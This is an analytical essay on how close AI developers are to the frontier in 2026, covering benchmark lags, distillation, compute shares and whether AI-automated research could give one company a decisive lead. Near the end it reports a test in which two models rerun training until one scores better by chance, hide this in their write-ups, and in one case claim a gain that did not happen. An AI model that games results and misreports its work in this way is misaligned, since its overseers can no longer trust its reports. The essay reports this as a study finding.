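Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's November 2026 model first, with 65 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, places GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, at about 62 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. The best score in late October was 58, so the frontier had reached the level of the OpenAI and Google models only in the previous few weeks.

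The leader among these three companies depends on the task. In early September, GPT-6 Astra was first on the ECI with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 five points ahead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke the ECI down by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in maths but scored 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although Kan and colleagues thought it poor at software engineering.

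Developers further back still lead on some tests. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, five developers each had the top score on at least one of its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was best at one set of command-line tasks, and a Meta model was best at working with long documents.

Meta's lag is harder to estimate. Its Muse Wonder had 44 points in November, just below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46 in October, which suggests a lag of three to six months. The stronger Muse Wonder Full might be closer to the frontier. In April, Meta's Muse Spark was only two months behind on the ECI. Amazon's Ergo reached the level of Claude Fable 5, which dates from 9 June, so it was 177 days behind on 3 December. Raschka calls Ergo the best open-weight model from the United States.

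The next group is at about the level of GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, a little over seven months earlier, or somewhat below it. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 on the public coding test that Amazon used, but 11 points lower on Amazon's private tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash tied with GLM-5.3 at 32 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, trailed GPT-5.5 on three of Amazon's four tests.

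Alibaba was probably in the same range, since it released its Qwen 3.6 Max preview in April and previewed a successor in July. xAI, Elon Musk's company, has fallen behind. In Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025), it was one of three leaders, alongside OpenAI and Google, but in late October 2026 no xAI model had more than 50 points on the new index.

Newer companies vary widely in how close they are to the frontier. In October, FutureSearch, a research and forecasting service, described Thinking Machines Lab as far from the frontier because its best models scored 25 and 26 on the older version of the index, while the top five scored 54 to 58. But by December, the lab's Inkling 2 Small was within 4 points of GPT-5.5 on all four of Amazon's tests and had overtaken GLM-5.3 on the private test. FutureSearch also noted that the well-funded start-ups Safe Superintelligence,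 Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs had no public models. Its median forecast for a frontier model from Reflection AI, another start-up, was October 2031.

The lags below are estimates for early December 2026, and those from Meta down are rougher. A dash means there was no comparable score.

| Developer | Model | Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | none |
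| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | about a month or less |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | about a month or less |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 3 months |
| Amazon | Ergo | – | 6 months |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 3 to 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 7 months or more |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 7 months or more |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | – | 7 months or more |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | – | 7 months or more |
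| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 preview | – | probably 6 to 12 months |
| xAI | Grok models | 50 or less | unclear, probably under 12 months |

Leading the field does not make a model good enough for every job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

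### The count, now and earlier

By these lags, three developers were within about a month of the frontier, four within three months and six within six months. Ten to thirteen were within a year, depending on whether one includes Alibaba, xAI and the phone maker Xiaomi, whose best open-weight model scored well on the older index in October.

No common index covers 2020, and few of the current tests existed in 2023, so the earlier columns come from release dates and are rougher.

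| Developers within | End of 2020 | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 months | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 months | about 3 | at least 3 | 10 to 13 |

At the end of 2020, OpenAI was the only developer at the frontier, with GPT-3, which had been out for about seven months. Google and Microsoft count as within a year only because they had built the largest language models before GPT-3. At the end of 2023, OpenAI was again alone at the frontier, with GPT-4. Anthropic and Google had models better than GPT-3.5 but not as good as GPT-4, which was nine months old. Several smaller developers were at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was thirteen months old, and would count as within a year if the limit were slightly looser. Llama 2, which Cloutier and colleagues call the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, was also at about this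 level.

The number of developers near the frontier has grown since 2023, but how much depends on which tests one trusts. If open-weight models are eight to ten months behind, as the private benchmarks in the WeirdML analysis suggest, Moonshot and Amazon drop out of the count of developers within six months of the frontier, leaving Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, likewise counted four substantial providers of closed models and found the open-weight field far more crowded. The count within a year would fall less, because most of the other developers already lag by seven months or more.

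### How often the lead changed

GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the ECI for longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI. The lead has changed more often since then. In Epoch's scores, ordered by release date, it passed from one company to another about nine times between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and November 2026.

Google took the lead on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3. Google regained the lead on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro and held it for 23 days. It led again for 14 days in February 2026. Anthropic had the lead by 1 September with Fable 5.1, OpenAI regained it within days with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back in November with Fable 5.2.

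The lead changed nine times in a little over two years, but the companies did not share it evenly. Between September 2024 and early March 2026, Google led for 53 days out of 539, and OpenAI for nearly all the rest. Some changes were also too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, when the margin of error on each score was several points. Still, since 2024 no company's best public model has gone unmatched by rivals for more than about seven months.

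Claim 1 therefore holds. Several developers have stayed near the frontier, mostly lagging by a few months, and no leader's margin has grown year after year. The claim holds most clearly for three American companies. The wider field of ten or more developers is where the frontier was six to twelve months ago, and much of it is further behind on private tests. This looks more like the oligopoly that Dafoe mentioned in 2020 than the many competing factions of the Industrial Revolution.

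The newest result fits the claim least well. On a chart by Globaia, which uses Epoch's scores, the best model's score rose from 122 points in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, with Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in early September, so the frontier gained 8 points in about ten weeks. At the earlier rate, that would have taken nearly seven months. Changes to the scale may explain part of the gain, and a single jump doesn't establish a trend. But if the frontier kept rising at that speed, a developer would trail by almost three times as many points for each month of lag as before.

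## How followers stay close to the leader

Followers may stay a few months behind the leader because they learn from it, or because they make the same discoveries on their own a few months later. The difference matters most if progress speeds up, because the lead then shrinks in one case and stays the same in the other. Daniel Kokotajlo worked this out between 2019 and 2021, after getting it wrong in print.

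### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage, based on military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if AI progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years should be as big an advantage as 30 years would have been then, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

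People objected that, to pull ahead, one project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project publishes or hoards each idea it finds, and can use all public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 900 ideas a year, the leader hoards 100 and its closest rival hoards 60. The leader gains 1,000 ideas and the rival 960, so the leader pulls further ahead although it produces only about a tenth of the world's ideas.

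Secret research can leak, spies can steal it, and a company short of money may have to sell products that others can copy. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks, spying and product sales would speed up as much as the research itself, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. He imagined the leading AI companies keeping their research secret and living on investors' money for about five years while their lead grew.

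In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), from around January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument, which had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If a developer has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If research speeds up and the rival gains 1,000 a year, catching up takes about four months, and the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas to stay three years ahead. The original argument sped up everyone's research but kept the lead at three years, which in this example gives the leader 2,700 extra ideas without explaining where they came from.

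How the lead changes depends on how much the projects share. If they share nothing, and each finds new ideas in proportion to those it already has, the lead in time stays fixed. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, its rival has 100, and both totals double every year. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows.

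If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public sources, the developer with the 300-idea hoard gains 1,000 ideas a year after the speed-up, 900 of them public and 100 its own. The rival gets the same 900 and finds, say, 90 more. After a year the leader is 310 ideas ahead, slightly more than before, but the rival can now gain that many in under four months. In Kokotajlo's comparison, the public ideas are a strong wind that provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally.

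When a reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas after all, Kokotajlo allowed that it might. The original argument would still fail where most ideas are public, because a 30-year lead at the old pace is 3,000 ideas and the leader has only 310. But if everyone hoarded their ideas, the distinction would matter, because the gap in ideas would keep growing. Kokotajlo concluded that gradual progress works against a decisive lead to the extent that many projects contribute to that progress. He still thought one company would probably have enough for a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

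The steady lags of 2024 to 2026 therefore don't prove that followers learn from leaders, because complete secrecy would also produce them. Companies that started late are better evidence. If every developer had to discover everything for itself, one that began in 2025 would be years behind. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, says many Chinese companies that began building large models only after DeepSeek's success came close to the best open models in about six months (quoted in Willison, 2025). To catch up that quickly, they must have borrowed a great deal from other developers.

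### Published research and people who change jobs

Followers take some of their methods from published work. A language model normally stores information about every earlier word of a text, so it needs more memory as the text gets longer. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention compresses this information into a store of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes a test of Moonshot's method against a similar one from an Alibaba model. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, Moonshot's method raised maths scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and a general-knowledge score by 5, so the developers adopted it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with a technical report and three of its tools for training models, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

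Developers of closed models reveal much less, but rivals can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built something comparable within seven months. Their version scored about 80 percent on one measure, compared with AlphaFold's 90, and probably used about half the computing power. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, had several imitators within months. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

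Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Because their chips are scarce, this suggests that they can't simply look up the answers. Large companies in the lead also learn from open papers, so publication shortens the time by which they lead without necessarily favouring followers.

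There is less evidence that followers keep up by hiring the leaders' staff. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, but doesn't count such moves or measure what knowledge the researchers took with them. Pay also tends to draw researchers toward the leaders. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers changing employers probably do more to keep the big Californian companies level with one another than to help developers further back.

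### Learning from a rival's answers

One of the leaks Kokotajlo listed in 2019 was selling a product that others can copy. Even if a company sells only a model's answers and keeps the weights and training methods hidden, those answers are good training material for other models. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to produce similar outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the practice is disputed when the teacher is a competitor's model.

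Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. The two reports cover different periods, so the daily rates, calculated here from the totals, are easier to compare.

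| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look serious, and outsiders can't check its traffic. Some of the exchanges also served other purposes, such as grading outputs or helping with research. Still, the number has grown sharply. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, but Anthropic counted about eighty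 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July.

Lambert estimated that the February totals for Moonshot and MiniMax came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He thought the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' results. Outputs from a strong teacher model sometimes make the student model worse, and finding out which ones help is a research problem.

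Copying helps a follower less with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, and generating them takes most of the compute. A follower can copy a teacher model's worked solutions, but it still needs the compute to generate its own model's attempts.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves by looking at DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had used only about 4 billion tokens to distill it into smaller models built by Alibaba. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94 percent on a set of maths problems, against R1's 97, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 and 34 percent. Distillation appeared to reduce the compute needed by a factor of hundreds or more for the maths,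 but only several-fold for the science. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. That would greatly help a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, but it probably wouldn't be enough to match the leader.

Unlike staff moves or espionage, distillation speeds up as the technology advances. Anthropic observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up only a little, which looks like an underestimate for distillation. Lambert thought it almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models. Tom Uren was similarly doubtful, titling a July 2026 newsletter *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

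A leader can prevent followers from distilling its best model by not selling access to it. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. But a company that withholds its best model loses the revenue from it, and Lambert didn't expect any leading developer to stop selling access soon.

### Cheaper training and scarce chips

Better methods also make it cheaper to reach any given capability. This helps everyone, so it doesn't reduce a gap in compute, but it does turn the gap into a delay. If the leader has G times as much compute as a follower, and progress is equivalent to everyone's compute growing by a factor of g each year, the follower's lag in years is

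log G / log g.

If methods available to all make training three times as efficient each year, and every developer's compute also quadruples each year, then g is 12 and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about eleven months behind. If copying and distillation make the follower's compute go three times as far, the lag drops to about six months. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the resulting lags are close to those of the better Chinese developers in 2026, and they don't depend on any follower being cleverer than the leader. The calculation also reproduces Kokotajlo's correction, since making progress twice as fast for everyone raises g to 144 and cuts the eleven-month lag to five and a half months.

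In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and American export controls make it difficult for Chinese companies to buy the best chips. Some people think this shortage has made Chinese companies more inventive. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to try a risky design that might save compute. A company about to start a huge training run tends to keep to methods it trusts, because it would lose far more if an experiment failed.

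A shortage of chips also holds developers back, because new ideas need testing, often at large scale, and most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments. Some inventions also save more compute as models grow, which favours the richest companies. Lambert thought Chinese developers were probably slightly more efficient out of necessity, but called it misleading to claim that they are substantially more efficient. Distillation is partly a response to the same shortage. A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay to generate training data with a rival's model, using the rival's computing power.

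### DeepSeek's R1

The first case to attract wide attention outside the field was R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It came about four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that long reasoning worked. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a tenfold difference. (It also warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.)

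Several factors seem to have combined to keep DeepSeek close to OpenAI. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach was worth trying. R1 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them at a time, which reduced the computing power it needed, an advantage for a company under export controls. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), technical commentators credited its low cost to this design, heavy use of reinforcement learning and ingenuity with limited hardware. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning to train on. If that is right, distillation also contributed, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much.

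DeepSeek's success then produced more followers. It published R1's weights, so others could learn from the model. Several Chinese companies began to release open models of their own, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, changed course and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from July 2026, got close to the leader by a different route. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available. It was also not cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts sharply with R1's pricing. Moonshot had also made its methods more efficient. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the gain over its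 predecessor K2 at about 2.5 times for the same compute.

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and noticeably less pleasant to use, but some of the results it published were very close. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42, GPT-5.6 Sol 39 and Fable 5 35. K3 trailed on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with 43.5 to Fable 5's 53.3. Moonshot chose these tests and ran many of them itself.

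Within a week, the White House offered an explanation when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days before K3 came out, and joked about a world record for training a frontier model. But the interval was about five weeks if counted from 9 June, the date Raschka uses for Fable.

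Even five weeks is too short to build a model of that size around another model's answers. It may be long enough to add some of those answers late in training, given how fast MiniMax had switched from one teacher model to another. Moonshot could also have used older models as teachers. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed to Chinese developers targeted its Opus models. That doesn't fit well with the White House's emphasis on Fable, but it supports the broader charge.

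In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that distillation, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but was "nothing close to the whole story". A preliminary estimate of K3's score on the Epoch index was right on the existing trend for Chinese models. After allowing for inflated benchmark results, he thought a model of 2.8 trillion parameters would have achieved most of K3's results anyway. This is evidence against a sudden gain from distilling Fable, but weaker evidence about distillation in general, because earlier Chinese models on the same trend may also have relied on it. Mowshowitz also expected it to be some time before Moonshot could make another such increase in size.

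### Whether a follower can pass the leader

Epoch AI thinks original innovation is the only way of making up for less compute that gives a developer a chance of overtaking the leader, while copied methods and distillation mainly help it catch up. The argument is intuitive, since a student model trained to reproduce a teacher model's answers has no obvious source of better ones, and its training can't start until the teacher is available.

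A model trained by distillation can surpass its teacher. Lambert cites Anthropic, whose mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. A developer can discard a teacher's mistakes, combine several teachers and then add its own reinforcement learning. Z.ai, for instance, drew on models from two American companies for its work on cybersecurity. A follower that gets within a few months of the frontier by copying also needs a far smaller invention to pass it than one starting two years behind.

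K3 beat both leading models on a few of Moonshot's tests, but no Chinese developer has yet taken the overall lead on the broad indexes. Since 2024, that lead has passed between American companies with far more compute. This could be because learning from a leader's outputs brings a follower close but doesn't let it pass, or because Chinese developers are short of chips. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if a developer that relies heavily on distillation got as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic, but that hasn't happened.

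### Who makes the discoveries

Claim 2 was that no developer out-innovates the rest of the world combined. There are no good figures for each developer's share of innovation. How quickly rivals match a new capability is a poor substitute, because it measures how fast ideas spread rather than who came up with them. For example, other companies reproduced o1's reasoning within months, but the idea came from OpenAI.

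The origins of the important ideas are a little more informative. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with modern language models built on the transformer design, scaling laws (which predict how much a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models. It credits companies with less compute with smaller advances, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and its more efficient method of reinforcement learning. So invention is concentrated among the richest developers, but more than one of them contributes. The lead has changed nine times since 2024, which also suggests that invention isn't limited to one company, because no company could have regained first place just by copying the leader.

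Claim 2 therefore probably holds, though the evidence is thin. It also offers less protection than the people Kokotajlo paraphrased had thought. In his model, a leader that produces only a tenth of the ideas can still pull ahead in ideas if it can use everyone else's and they can't use its own. He also guesses that 30 percent of the relevant research might be enough for a decisive advantage, which is well below the half a leader would need to out-innovate everyone else combined.

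## What could still put one developer far ahead

Nobody can directly measure a developer's share of the world's AI research, but research needs chips, and Epoch AI estimates that no developer had much more than a tenth of the world's supply at the end of 2025. To pull far ahead, a developer would need many more chips than its rivals, or would have to get far more out of the chips it has. The second could happen without outsiders noticing if a company's AI systems took over its research and it kept the results to itself.

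### Chips and money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of them. The total is uncertain because Epoch works from chip sales and assumes that chips go into service three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the three companies' share was closer to 30 percent than to 20.

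The companies that own the most AI compute don't always use the most. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much each developer uses for research, training and serving customers. The last column below divides its median estimates by 16 million.

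| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, yet a year later Anthropic had the better public model. The lag formula in the previous section suggests why an advantage this size matters so little. If a year of progress is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute, having 1.5 times as much compute puts a developer about two months ahead. To be a year ahead through compute alone, a developer would need twelve times as much as its closest rival.

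The leading companies' share of the world's compute is growing, though. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. But the two would split that share, and unless one grew much faster than the other, neither would have anything like a twelvefold advantage.

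The leading developers' compute probably can't keep quadrupling every year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Once these developers use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total, and the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep the total growing fourfold. A slowdown wouldn't close the existing gaps in compute, and the same gap would leave a developer further behind in time. If each year compute only doubled and methods still became three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind instead of eleven.

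A lead can also bring in the money to extend it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from xAI, including all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that falls behind can end up supplying one of the leaders. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says that a leader also finds it easier to attract talent and investment, may collect more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. Most of these advantages presumably existed between 2023 and 2026 too, but the number of developers near the frontier still grew, so they can't be overwhelming.

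The gap in compute is much larger between countries. In 2025, Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Z.ai combined by a factor of ten, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers hadn't changed much. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly, although Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, said that China may be falling further behind in AI. Compute is therefore a good explanation for a lasting American lead over China, but not for a large lead by one American company over the others.

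### Models that stay inside the company

Public lags leave out models that are not on sale. On 26 June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was offering its newest leading model to the general public. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Claude Fable 5 was off the market under a US export-control directive, and that OpenAI was giving GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". A comparison with the models on sale that day would have made followers look closer to the leaders than they had two weeks earlier, although nobody had caught up.

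Unreleased models make it hard to say which of the three leaders is ahead. Their public models are within about a month of each other. If one company has an internal model four months better than anything it sells, and another's is only one month better, the true gap between them differs from the public one by three months. There are signs that some unreleased models are substantially better than those on sale. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of new mathematical results as publicity for future models, which suggests that unreleased models produced at least some of them. Outsiders can learn more only if a company lets them in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also taken on "somewhat embedded evaluators".

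To build a long secret lead, a company would have to give up income. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If it stopped selling, it could roughly double its research compute, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019, when DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year, that a leading project could live on investors' money for about five years. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone. Five years at that rate would cost $250 billion. A large state could afford that, but few investors would put it into a company with nothing to sell. A company could more realistically hold back its best model and sell its second best, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models.

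### AI that does the research

A company would gain the most from holding back its best model if that model could do AI research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the feedback loop in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A developer has a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Its AI finds better ways to use them to build a better AI, which then uses the same chips and data even more efficiently. If the loop runs long enough before it fizzles out, ten years of progress might take six months.

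Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast new improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement makes the AI twice as productive at research. If the next improvement requires twice as much work, it takes as long as the last one, and progress is steady. Progress accelerates if the next improvement requires less than twice the work and slows if it requires more. Experiments can also slow progress, because even a cleverer researcher has to wait for a training run to finish.

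An accelerating loop would make a short lead matter more, even if the lead never got longer. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes eight months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A rival starts from the same level three months after the leader, when the leader is already about 1.3 times as capable. After 15 months the leader has completed four doublings, while the rival has had 12 months and completed two, so the leader is now four times as capable.

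The lead in time would also grow if the rival couldn't use equally good AI models for research. Competitors can use a developer's best model in their own research if it is for sale, so the developer gains an advantage by keeping the model to itself or by having more chips to run copies of it. Epoch AI expects this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same, but judged in April 2026 that the effect was no more than noticeable.

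By autumn, METR had concluded from its stay at Anthropic that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Patel also cites Anthropic's figures, in which Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the 10 percent of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in a single summer. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from rather vague instructions. METR's finding is the most informative of these, because spending on agents is weak evidence of what they achieve. But METR's own tests are having problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty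 and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

None of this amounts to a closed loop, in which AI designs its successor without human help, and Anthropic said in June that nobody had reached that point. Epoch AI tested one part of the loop in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to invent a new training method. The target was to match a recent method, devised by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper about that method.

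On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method was much slower. Adjusted for time, the figure was 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then played this down or left it out of their write-ups. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were probably trained on the paper, but they still didn't match its results.

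The test covered only one task, and the two main models tested were no longer the best by the time Epoch published. It also tested whether AI could replace a researcher completely, but a company could gain a good deal from AI that does a quarter of the work. Still, the result is some evidence against full automation within months. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most tests overstate progress because they use narrow tasks with results that are easy to check.

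Patel thinks AI research consists largely of such tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability, and that AI companies care even less about deep theory than mathematicians do. The companies want to know whether a recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. On this view, AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But the models in Epoch's test failed to find the method, even though it was the kind of recipe Patel has in mind and there was a clear score to beat.

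In the conversation with Patel two weeks later, Erdil said that the evidence for a runaway loop was too weak to justify high confidence. He gives about a 20 percent chance that one will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, who was also there, puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Even Erdil's estimate is high for an event that could end the competition if only one developer achieved it. But the three leading companies are so close that they might automate their research within weeks of each other, and the outcome would then depend on how quickly the loop accelerated progress.

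### How long a lead would have to be

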